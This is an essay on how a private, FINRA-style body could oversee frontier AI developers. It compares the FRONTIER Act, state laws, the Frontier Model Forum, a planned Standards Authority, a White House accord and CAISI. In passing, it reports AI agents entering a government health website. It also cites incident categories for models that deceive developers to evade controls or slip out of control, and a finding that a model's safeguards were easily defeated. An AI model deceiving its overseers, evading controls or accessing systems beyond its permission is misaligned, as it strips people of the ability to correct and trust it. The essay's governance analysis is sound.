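FINRA, the private body that polices American brokers, doesn't depend on its members' goodwill. Quinn Emanuel's *FINRA Under Fire* explains that brokers have had to belong to a registered association since 1983, and that FINRA is the only one. It charges members fees, investigates suspected offences, prosecutes them before its own hearing officers and imposes fines. Its rules have the force of law once the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the government's markets regulator, approves them. The maximum penalty, expulsion, forces a broker to close its securities business, a loss that can easily exceed the gain from a violation.

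The threat of losing their whole business evidently doesn't deter all brokers. AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine's Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority* reports that in 2019 FINRA accused Alpine Securities, a broker in Salt Lake City, of charging unreasonable fees and misusing customers' assets. In 2022 a FINRA panel barred the firm and ordered it to pay more than $2.3 million in restitution. The following year FINRA began a faster procedure to expel Alpine because it had determined that the firm had violated a cease-and-desist order more than 35,000 times.

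Alpine argued that FINRA is unconstitutional whichever way a court classifies it. If it is private, Congress has given it government power without enough supervision. If it is part of the government, its hearing officers should have been appointed the way government officers are. In November 2024 a federal appeals court accepted a small part of the first argument and barred FINRA from expelling Alpine before the SEC could review the decision. The Yale Journal on Regulation explains that expulsion differs from other penalties because the firm must close its trading business, and a later review can't undo that.

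The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2025. On the same day, FINRA proposed a rule requiring SEC review before any such expulsion takes effect. Venable's *Supreme Court Denies Certiorari to Decide FINRA Authority* (2025) says the outcome leaves FINRA's structure intact, "at least for now".

In April 2026 District Judge Beryl Howell ruled for FINRA on seven of Alpine's eight claims. She held that FINRA is a private body and that the SEC supervises it closely enough. The remaining claim, that firms facing FINRA penalties have a right to a jury trial, would have to go directly to an appeals court, according to Bloomberg Law's *Finra Gets Brokers' Challenge to Enforcement Power Tossed* (2026). Financial Planning's *Alpine to appeal latest defeat in challenge of FINRA's constitutionality* reports that Alpine was planning another appeal, about seven years after FINRA's first complaint.

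Other challenges continue. In March 2026 a different appeals court rejected a case brought by Eric Smith, who controlled a brokerage, but suggested that he might have obtained a jury trial if he had raised the argument in time. One of the judges noted that brokers used to consent to private discipline by choosing to join an exchange, and questioned whether this reasoning still holds now that Congress has made membership compulsory. In April two other firms sued in Delaware. According to Quinn Emanuel, they allege that FINRA's public accusation drove away business before any hearing.

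An AI body with the power to keep a model off the market would probably face similar arguments. A seven-week delay could erase a developer's whole lead, and a successful appeal wouldn't restore it. It would be legally safer for the private body to investigate and a government official to issue the order.

| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO | FINRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Voluntary | Voluntary, but universal | Compulsory |
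| Who checks members | The members themselves | INPO staff and peers from other plants | FINRA staff |
| Strongest threat | Expulsion, which it never used | Referral to a regulator that can close plants | Fines and expulsion from the industry |
| Government's role | None in the programme | Inspects plants itself | Approves rules and reviews penalties |

King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation may need explicit sanctions from "informed outsiders", people who are independent of the industry but know enough to judge a company. Comparing the three industries can't prove this, because they differ in too many other ways. The best support comes from changes within the chemical industry, where results seem to have improved after the association added outside checks and discipline.

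### When a shared reputation is enough

Companies sometimes police each other even without formal sanctions, because customers and voters blame the whole industry for one company's mistake. In the 1980s, only people living within a few miles of a chemical plant told chemical companies apart.

Suppose a safeguard costs a developer $50 million a year and prevents an average of $120 million a year in lost sales, spread equally over six developers. The developer would save only $20 million, so it has no financial reason to buy the safeguard. But the other five would save a total of $100 million, which gives them a strong reason to pressure it to do so. A developer with half of all sales would save $60 million and would buy the safeguard without any pressure. This is one reason large companies often lead such programmes.

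In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008), Michael Barnett and Andrew King found that an accident at one chemical company tended to hurt the share prices of others, and that this harm shrank after the industry's Responsible Care programme began. Yet members hadn't cut their emissions any faster than non-members, so the programme may have protected their reputation without making their factories cleaner.

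Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, identifies three problems that arise when one company's failure harms a whole industry. Companies may join to hide their carelessness, members may become less careful once they have joined, and others may benefit without contributing. Nash, who studied trade associations' environmental codes, similarly notes that companies that stay out still get many of the benefits of an association's work.

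A shared reputation probably has less influence on developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. If a criminal misuses a downloaded copy, the developer may never learn of it, and the public may blame the criminal rather than the developer. A developer that gives its model away also has fewer sales to lose. Most importantly, expelling the developer doesn't delete the copies, so a body has to influence the developer before the model is released.

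Foreign developers may depend on customers and officials who ignore an American body. DeepSeek, for instance, would have good reason to doubt the fairness of a group of its American competitors. But if a DeepSeek model caused a disaster, people might well lose trust in Google's models too. Members can't avoid this risk by behaving well, so they have an interest in making membership attractive to outsiders.

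Warnings about urgent dangers should go to everyone, so the body needs to offer its members other benefits. It could offer a test result that several governments accept. If a developer would otherwise pay $2 million for each of three national tests, a shared result would save it $6 million, which would easily justify dues of $3.2 million. Votes on future standards would also attract companies, especially those that fear the founders will write the rules to suit themselves.

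If benefits aren't enough, a government can make compliance a condition of selling in its market. Australia's planned rules would do this for foreign developers with Australian customers, but it is unclear whether a company "operates" in Australia if Australians only download its model.

### Reporting incidents

A neutral body can't punish or correct what it doesn't know about, so laws that require incident reports would help it even if they don't mention it. Illinois passed such a law, SB 315, in July 2026. It requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026).

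A proposed federal law, the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), has similar deadlines. Its 72 hours start when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, which prevents a long internal investigation from delaying the report. The bill lists four kinds of incident:

- theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), or unauthorised access to them
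- harm from a catastrophic risk, such as a single event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people
- loss of control of a model
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

Many near misses would fall outside this list, and a joint body could collect those.

Australia announced its plan on 10 November 2026, after OpenAI's agents got into a government health website, including a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The government called OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. The plan doesn't yet define an incident or set a deadline for reporting one.

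A duty to report can fail for the same reason as a duty to submit to review. Suppose reporting an incident costs a developer $20 million in lost business and legal trouble. If the developer hides the incident, there is a 25% chance that the truth comes out and costs it $60 million. Hiding therefore costs $15 million on average, so a developer that cares only about money will stay silent. If the law reduced the cost of reporting to $10 million, the same developer would report.

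Limiting how officials can use a voluntary report against the company that made it could reduce that disadvantage. An Australian parliamentary committee recommended such protection in October. Piper Alderman points out that the November plan doesn't mention it, although the government has accepted a separate recommendation to explore the idea. The protection should cover the information in the report but not the conduct it reveals, or companies could escape punishment for serious negligence by confessing first.

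Public reports would also let researchers compare members with non-members. King and Lenox could study Responsible Care only because the government published each factory's emissions. The FRONTIER Act would give outsiders much less information, because the government's annual incident reports would contain only anonymous, combined figures. A joint body could provide the missing detail by requiring its members to publish reports of their own incidents once they have fixed the problem.

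### California and Illinois

In September 2026 California passed two laws on outside checks of AI. Neither requires developers to use such checks. SB 813 requires a state agency to set criteria by the start of 2028 and to start designating independent verification organisations, which are private bodies with proven skill in assessing AI risks. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors with standards for independence and integrity, as CIO Dive reports.

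The final text of SB 813, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), explicitly doesn't require any developer to hire a verifier. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. An earlier version would have protected developers from civil liability for harm caused by certified models, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). That protection would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification, but also a reason to prefer lenient certifiers.

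Illinois is the first state to require outside audits. Under SB 315, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer, according to Carahsoft, and must be able to see unredacted documents, according to Wilson Sonsini. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days.

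According to DLA Piper (2026), the Illinois auditor checks whether a developer complies with the part of the law on safety frameworks, which are developers' own published plans for managing catastrophic risks. A developer with an undemanding plan could therefore pass easily. The fines are also small, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). If a violation has a 25% chance of being detected, a $1 million fine deters only developers who would gain less than $250,000 from it.

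### The verification clause in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would come closest to giving private reviewers real power. Six House members from both parties introduced it in July 2026, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). If Congress doesn't pass it before the new session begins in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

The bill would require annual audits of developers that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years and had revenue above $50 million in that period. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also have to hire a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier would judge whether the developer's safeguards are adequate, including those for models the developer uses only internally.

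The procedure would work as follows:

1. The verifier reports at least every six months, and sends the report to the government and the developer at the same time. The developer therefore can't ask for changes before officials see it.
2. The developer has 14 days to explain how it will fix any problems.
3. The verifier has seven days to judge whether those plans are adequate.
4. If the verifier ever concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.
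5. The Secretary can then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use.

According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office (2026), an initial order would expire after 45 days, and a final one after 90 unless the Secretary made a new finding. This resembles INPO's relationship with the nuclear regulator, except that referral would be compulsory. It also avoids the main difficulty in the Alpine case, because a government official would make the irreversible decision.

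The penalties are large enough to matter. A developer could owe up to $1 million a day for each violation, so a single violation could reach the $160 million needed in the opening example after 160 days. Defying an emergency order would cost up to $10 million a day, which could reach that amount in 16 days. But a developer that skipped one four-week review and then complied would still come out ahead, since it would owe at most $28 million for a single violation.

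Supporters favor competing private verifiers. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* argues that this approach would attract talented engineers and let each verifier build a track record. It traces the idea to a 2023 proposal by legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark, in which the government sets goals and licensed private regulators compete to achieve them. Some in the industry object that the checks are too intrusive. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes a critic who called the auditing regime in an earlier draft "aggressive".

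The greater worry is that developers would choose their own verifiers, so verifiers might compete to be lenient. The bill tries to prevent this with rules on conflicts of interest, and a verifier could lose its licence if models it approved turned out to be unsafe. But the bill protects verifiers from almost all lawsuits except those over wilful misconduct. Few firms might take on the work without this protection, since one disaster could bankrupt them, but the protection also gives verifiers one less reason to be careful. Here too, a joint body could help by assigning the verifiers itself, which would reduce the temptation to be lenient.

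The size thresholds leave another gap. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Obernolte's office, quotes a sponsor who praises the bill for covering only a "handful of companies". This limit spares start-ups, but a developer that found a cheap way to build a dangerous model would escape both the audit and the verifier. Officials could raise the thresholds but not lower them, even though dangerous models are likely to become cheaper to build.

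### Which laws would give a private body force

| Law or plan | Outside check | Penalty | What a private body would gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | Optional | None for going without | Official recognition, and some influence in lawsuits |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Annual audit from 2028 | Up to $1m, then up to $3m | Steady demand for audits, but little deterrence |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Annual audit, plus a licensed verifier for the largest developers | Up to $1m a day per violation, or $10m for defying an emergency order | A direct route from a private finding to a government order |
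| Australia's plan | Independent evaluation | "Significant", but undecided | Possibly a lot, depending on the legislation |

The FRONTIER Act would offer the most, but an NAO run by developers would have trouble qualifying as a verifier. Verifiers have to show that they are independent of the AI industry, and an NAO could hardly do that if its members fund it and fill its board. California's law similarly requires verifiers to be free from the control of the companies they assess. Founders who want a licence would therefore need an independent board and funding that no member controls, or would have to leave verification to a separate organisation.

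A member-run NAO's standards could still gain legal force. The House of Representatives bill would require developers to comply with their own published safety frameworks. If a member promised in its framework to follow the NAO's testing standard, breaking the standard would also break the law. The member could withdraw the promise, but would have to publish its reasons within 30 days if the change was significant.

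The bill would also override state laws on audits and incident reports, including the one in Illinois. Replacing a weak audit with a stronger one would be a good trade, unless Congress removed the verification clause during negotiations but kept the override.

Founders can copy the most useful part of INPO without waiting for any of these laws. The membership agreement could allow the staff to report a serious violation to a named government agency without asking the board. Members should agree to this before anyone has broken a rule, because a company that already needs reporting will vote against it.

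## Judging the bodies that AI developers have built and proposed

No American law yet requires AI developers to answer to a joint body, so any body they set up now is voluntary. They have run one, the Frontier Model Forum, since 2023. Another, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, is still mostly a proposal described in news reports. A government or donor deciding whether to support either one needs to ask the same questions about both, and about the alternatives, to compare them.

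### A scorecard

In 2001 Provan and Milward, who had earlier compared the mental health systems of four American cities, proposed judging a network at three levels. At the community level, an evaluator asks whether the people the network is meant to serve are better off. At the network level, the evaluator asks whether membership grows, whether members duplicate each other's services and what the collaboration costs to run. At the member level, the evaluator asks whether each organisation gains money, standing or better results by taking part.

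A network can do well at one level and badly at another. For example, six developers might save millions on testing contracts without making models any safer for the public. Provan and Milward treated benefit to the community as the broadest test, because a network should provide something its members couldn't provide separately. They had in mind publicly funded health and social services, whose clients can complain. An AI reviewer's community is everyone a model might harm, and most of those people will never hear of the reviewer.

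Five measures would give the three levels some numbers:

| Measure | How to count it | Main level |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Median days from a request for review to a finding | Member |
| Duplication | Tests that repeat another reviewer's method on the same model | Network |
| Financial dependence | Largest payer's share of the budget | Network |
| Coverage | Share of frontier models that the body examines | Community |
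| Candour | Findings published against a member's interest | Community |

Each measure is easy to game on its own. A reviewer can be fast by being superficial, so its speed means little unless it also catches dangerous models that outsiders have planted. Coverage depends on who defines a frontier model. The Standards Authority could claim to cover 100% of the frontier by counting only its three founders' best models. Somebody else should therefore draw up the list, and it should include models that developers use only internally. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article, reports that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic think their companies' most powerful internal models, which a count of released models would miss, can no longer be safely released.

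A body's candour can only be judged over time. Suppose one review in five should produce a finding that the developer would rather hide. A competent and honest body would still have an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) of making no such findings in its first ten reviews, but less than a 0.5% chance in its first 24. A clean record is therefore unremarkable in the first few months but suspicious after about a year of regular reviews.

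Adding the five measures into one score would be a mistake, because a body that publishes nothing could then make up for it with perfectly equal dues.

### The Frontier Model Forum

Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded the Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. It is close to a standard NAO because representatives of the member companies make up its board, and the companies' fees pay for a small staff under an executive director, Chris Meserole.

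The Forum doesn't appear to publish what each member pays. American non-profits generally have to disclose their tax returns, but these needn't show individual members' dues. With six payers, the largest must contribute at least a sixth of the fees. Its share could be much higher if dues depend on revenue, and the Forum could settle the question by publishing that share.

The Forum also supports the AI Safety Fund, which the founding companies and several philanthropists started in October 2023 with more than $10 million. The fund pays outside researchers, including those who built the virology test described earlier. It is useful but small, since $10 million is 1% of what Anthropic alone expects to invest in its partnership with Accenture.

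The Forum's other output is its briefs, technical reports and exchange of threat data. It doesn't test its members' models, approve releases, publish findings about a named member or punish anyone, so its scores for speed and candour are blank. The blanks are a fair criticism of what the members asked for, but not of the staff, who were never asked to review models.

The Forum looks healthy at the level of the member, since all six companies still belong after more than two years. This is weaker evidence than the chipmakers' loyalty to SEMATECH, though, because a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can keep up a modest membership with little thought. At the level of the network, the Forum has added two members and several services since it began, but xAI and the Chinese developers remain outside.

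The Forum's effect on the community is unknown, since its members might have exchanged some of the same warnings without it. The strongest hint that the Forum isn't enough is that three of its members are planning another body instead of giving the Forum more power. One possible reason is that Meta would have to agree to expand the Forum, and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has spoken against new AI regulation.

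### Where the Standards Authority came from

Demis Hassabis proposed the new body in July 2026, while he was running Google DeepMind. *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that his plan included the possibility of slowing the industry down, in addition to the pre-release review and independent board described earlier. The Straits Times quotes him as expecting most of the money to come from industry because the body would need to attract excellent technical staff and pay for large amounts of computing power.

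Federal backing seemed likely at first. On 23 July, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* said that the industry and the administration could soon agree on a body modelled on FINRA, and that the design choices then being made would decide whether it worked. Two months later, the government no longer had a role in the plan.

There are two accounts of why, both based on unnamed people who spoke to The Information. 李 reports that the White House considered a public-private regulator and drafted an executive order, but stalled after Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed the idea. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that the draft didn't win enough support inside the administration. Both could be true, since the executives' public opposition would have made officials more reluctant.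 According to 李, the White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government took any further part.

The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reports that the companies began their discussions before Amodei called for coordination in his essay of 12 September. So the project was not simply a reaction to the essay, though the essay made it much more visible.

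### What is confirmed and what is not

Most of what the public knows about the Standards Authority comes from one article that relied on unnamed sources. Other outlets repeated its claims, and their reports can look like independent confirmation when they aren't. Stan's article says its outlet had not verified the report.

| Claim | Who stands behind it |
|---|---|
| Hassabis proposed an industry-funded body to test models before release | Hassabis, in July |
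| OpenAI is working with Anthropic and Google on a body based on his proposal | OpenAI, on 15 September |
| The body's name, functions and planned launch date | Unnamed people, through The Information |
| The candidates for its leadership | Unnamed people, through The Information |
| The failure of the draft executive order | Unnamed people, through The Information |

Besides the reported functions described in the section on testing, the body would set the benchmarks that determine which models need an evaluation. Those benchmarks would therefore also determine how much of the industry falls under its rules.

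According to 李, the working group has discussed who might serve as chief executive, chair and scientific adviser. The names include Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump administration on AI; Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden; Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state; and David Friedberg, an entrepreneur and investor. For scientific adviser, the group considered Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises the American government's testing centre, CAISI. Nobody had yet approached some of these people, and the sources couldn't say whether all of them were still under consideration.

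The list suggests that the planners want standing with both political parties, which would help with outsiders. It also shows how hard it is to find an expert without ties. A body that certifies auditors might have to certify METR, and Barnes would have to stay out of that decision. Christiano has a connection to one of the three founders and to the government centre whose work the new body might duplicate. These ties don't disqualify either of them, since people with no connection to the field would probably know too little about it. But the charter should specify in advance which decisions each must leave to others.

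The division of work with CAISI was still undecided in September. Some members of the working group wanted to add tests to those CAISI already runs. If both bodies ran the same questions through the same harness, developers would wait twice for the same results. A sensible split would have the government run tests that need secret knowledge, such as details of nuclear weapons, and the private body run those that need many testers and a lot of computing power.

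The body's coverage is also unsettled. The planners expected to leave out Meta and many open-source developers at first, but these developers could come under the standards later if their models reached the threshold. The three founders make up 43% of a list of seven developers: Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceX (which owns xAI), DeepSeek and Zhipu AI. The list is debatable, and counting companies gives a developer with one model the same weight as a developer with ten. By this count, the body would start with less than half of the field unless more companies joined.

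### Its status in December 2026

The Information reported in September that the three companies hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. An aggregator later claimed that they had formally launched it in early October, but neither the companies nor any established news outlet seems to have confirmed this. A 2 December Axios article, reposted by Ya Libnan, reviewed events since Amodei's first essay. It lists the White House accord and several new statements by the companies, but no standards body. One omission proves little, but the article would probably have mentioned the launch of a joint regulator by the three leading developers. As of early December, it is safest to describe the body as a plan that one company has confirmed in outline and that nobody has shown to be operating.

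Hassabis, who proposed the body, gave up running Google's AI work in August and is now chair of Google DeepMind. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) reports that he plans to spend more time on policy. The change could help the project because he is now further from the products the body would examine. But he remains at Google and is also backing other efforts, including the British prime minister's call for a global agreement to keep humans in control of AI.

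The body hasn't opened, so it has no results to judge, but its design already limits some of them. If only the three founders pay, the largest will provide at least a third of the budget, twice the minimum share for the largest of six payers. Stan reports that nobody has specified the body's enforcement powers. Nobody has said whether it would publish a finding that a founder wanted to suppress, either. Anyone the planners ask for support could reasonably require answers on both points before agreeing.

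### The White House accord

On 29 September, five days after The Information's report, President Trump and six companies signed a different arrangement. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. The White House presented it together with an executive order. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

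The accord creates no joint body. Each company builds its own controls, hires its own auditor and has its own directors check whether it has kept its word. The White House published dates for these steps after meeting the signers on 3 December, according to CNA:

- By 31 December 2026, each company should have an internal team and an external auditor to monitor model safety. It should also announce how it will introduce controls that, among other things, keep models from getting into outside systems in unexpected ways.
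- By 31 January 2027, each should have minimum internal standards for those controls.
- By the same date, each "will aim" to have an independent committee of its board meet to review compliance.

The dates are the most useful part, because anyone can check in February whether six auditors have been hired. The wording on the board committee is looser than the wording on the standards, so a company that misses that meeting could say it had only promised to aim for it.

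On the scorecard, the accord does best on coverage. Its signers include five of the seven developers on the list (71%), plus Nvidia. It does worst on financial dependence, since each auditor gets its whole fee from the company it audits. Duplication is also likely to be high, with as many as six auditors each developing their own methods for similar dangers.

The accord may be both broad and weak because each company chooses its own auditor and sets its own minimum, so a reluctant member has to do little. Zuckerberg and Huang reportedly helped to stop a public-private regulator, yet both of their companies signed the accord. That brings in Meta, which the Standards Authority would at first leave out.

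The accord and the Standards Authority could also complement each other. The accord creates demand for auditors but doesn't define a good audit, and one of the Authority's reported functions is to set qualifications for auditors. If the Authority published a common method in early 2027, the six auditors could adopt it for their second year. If the method comes later, each company will have got used to its own and will have a reason to defend it.

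*The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), from the libertarian Cato Institute, discusses a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" by the White House and leading developers, which may be the accord or a companion to it. Londono considers the commitment in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation but says that it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

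### A government-run reviewer

CAISI already does some of what the private bodies only promise. It tests models from several developers under the agreements described earlier, and it has published results that a developer would have preferred to keep private, such as its finding that known techniques easily defeated a Claude model's safeguards. In September 2025 it published a critical evaluation of DeepSeek's models. A government reviewer doesn't need the developer's consent to test open models like these, because anyone can download them. Readers may wonder, though, whether an American agency would be as blunt about an American company.

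CAISI's main weakness is that it depends on one government. *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that its director, Chris Fall, left in July and that the centre then had no permanent head. President Trump has called warnings about the dangers of AI "hoaxes", according to The Straits Times, and his view may make it hard for the centre to get money or publish an alarming result. Responsibility within the government has also become less clear. Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn't leave workers behind* describes a new White House Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, which is supposed to plan for threats that very advanced AI makes possible.

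A stronger government reviewer could avoid some of these problems. Congress could give the reviewer's director a fixed term and require the reviewer to publish findings on a schedule. But it would probably take years to grow as large as the companies' own testing teams, and it would still have authority in only one country. Britain wants to use its presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, to build what The National calls a regulatory "coalition of the willing", so other governments may also test the same models.

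| Measure | Frontier Model Forum | Standards Authority (planned) | White House accord | CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Does no reviews | Unknown | No audits yet | Not published regularly |
| Duplication | May reduce it through shared definitions | Depends on the split with CAISI | Probably high | Some, with other governments |
| Largest payer | At least 17% of fees | At least 33% if only the founders pay | 100% of each auditor's fee | 100%, from one government |
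| Coverage of the seven developers | 57%, for guidance and threat data | 43% at first | 71%, for controls and audits | 57% by agreement |
| Findings against a member's interest | None about a named member | None | None yet | Some |

The coverage figures aren't directly comparable, because reading the Forum's guidance is far less demanding than handing over a model. Together, the columns show a trade-off. The arrangements that require less have attracted more American developers or kept them longer, but only the one that developers don't fund has a record of awkward findings. This could be a coincidence, since there are only four cases and two have barely started.

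### The case for leaving it to the industry

Supporters of an industry body usually argue first that companies can act faster than government. The administration's draft order stalled, and Congress passed nothing in the eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, while three companies that agree can set up a body in months. The companies' record is less impressive than this suggests, since the Forum took about a year just to agree on terms for exchanging threat data. The Standards Authority will have been quicker if it opens by early 2027, about six months after the first public report of the talks.

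Hassabis's argument is about money and expertise. Developers employ most of the people who know how to test frontier models, and they can afford to hire more. Anthropic alone raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). A body with the $40 million budget from the earlier example would cost about 0.05% of that. But the need for developers' money is a poor reason to let them run the body, because it can charge them instead. The American nuclear regulator recovers most of its budget from the companies it regulates, and they have no seats on its commission. The argument from expertise is stronger, although METR's work at Anthropic shows that skilled reviewers don't have to be on a developer's payroll.

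Amodei describes a further mechanism, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says that after a few recruits do so, those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. He thinks customers and the press sometimes have the same effect. If he is right, a voluntary body could raise standards without the power to punish, because companies that stayed out would lose staff.

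He is describing his own company's influence, so his account needs independent support. The embedded evaluators offer a partial test. OpenAI promised almost immediately to match Anthropic's commitment, as he would predict, but its assessors then got much less freedom to talk to employees than the original promise implied. Companies competing for reputation may adopt the name of a practice faster than the practice itself. A joint body could help by defining what a company must do before it can use the name.

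Amodei doesn't think voluntary action is enough. He has written that the only way to make every company comply is to "mandate it in law", so he is better described as a supporter of industry bodies for the time being.

### The case against

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026), who studies political communication, doubts that the industry should police itself at all. He agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race when it asked for a slower one. It had been profitable for two quarters in a row and was preparing to sell shares. A leader has an interest in rules that preserve the current order, even if its fears are sincere. A self-interested proposal can still be a good one, but Karpf's point is that someone else should check the details.

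David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, makes the charge of capture from the opposite political direction. He argues that large developers can spread the cost of compliance over one family of models, whereas companies that adapt many small models for business use can't. A business with 50 customised models that each needed a $2 million test would have to pay $100 million. Sacks was attacking Amodei's proposed law, but the objection applies equally to a private body whose approval customers come to expect.

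Testing the original model once and exempting versions that add no dangerous ability would only partly solve the problem, because further training can also remove a model's safeguards, and safety advocates have long worried about small models that anyone can download and alter. A cheap screening test for modified models would address most of these concerns. The founders would have to design it before launch, since small companies are unlikely to trust a body that promises to consider their needs later.

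Aidan Gomez's objection that a few large companies are writing the rules would be fairly easy to address, because the planners haven't decided who can join. Giving smaller developers seats on the committee that defines a frontier model would address it better than a general promise to consult them. If the founders settle the definition before inviting others, his word "cartel" will look accurate.

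The objection with the most serious consequences is that a private body could take the place of law. Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation isn't enough for AI, according to Stan. In 李's account, the White House gave the companies' lack of agreement as a reason to wait, which is some evidence that displacement is already happening. Companies can also satisfy the demand for action with statements. On 4 December, executives from six of them went to Buckingham Palace for the launch of principles that they had helped to write, which aren't meant to shape future regulation. A person who had worked with the Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by creating a new organisation, whether or not it solves the problem.

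Defenders can answer that there was no law to displace. Congress was occupied with the November elections and the administration opposed new regulation, so the only alternative to a private body in 2026 was nothing. This is a fair description of the autumn, but it may not hold once the new Congress meets in 2027. By that summer, the body could become an excuse for inaction.

Some critics wouldn't accept any of these arrangements. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, wants to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control, and has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to do so. For someone who holds this view, even a perfect reviewer would be approving AI that nobody should build. A scorecard can't settle whether those models should exist, because it only measures how well a body examines them.

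The fear of displacement is easier to address. The founders could write into the charter that the body will hand its tests and records to a public reviewer if Congress creates one, and that it won't lobby against such a law. Members could still lobby on their own, so the body should also publish each member's position on any bill that would replace it. A developer that praised the joint body in public but opposed the law in private would then have to explain why.
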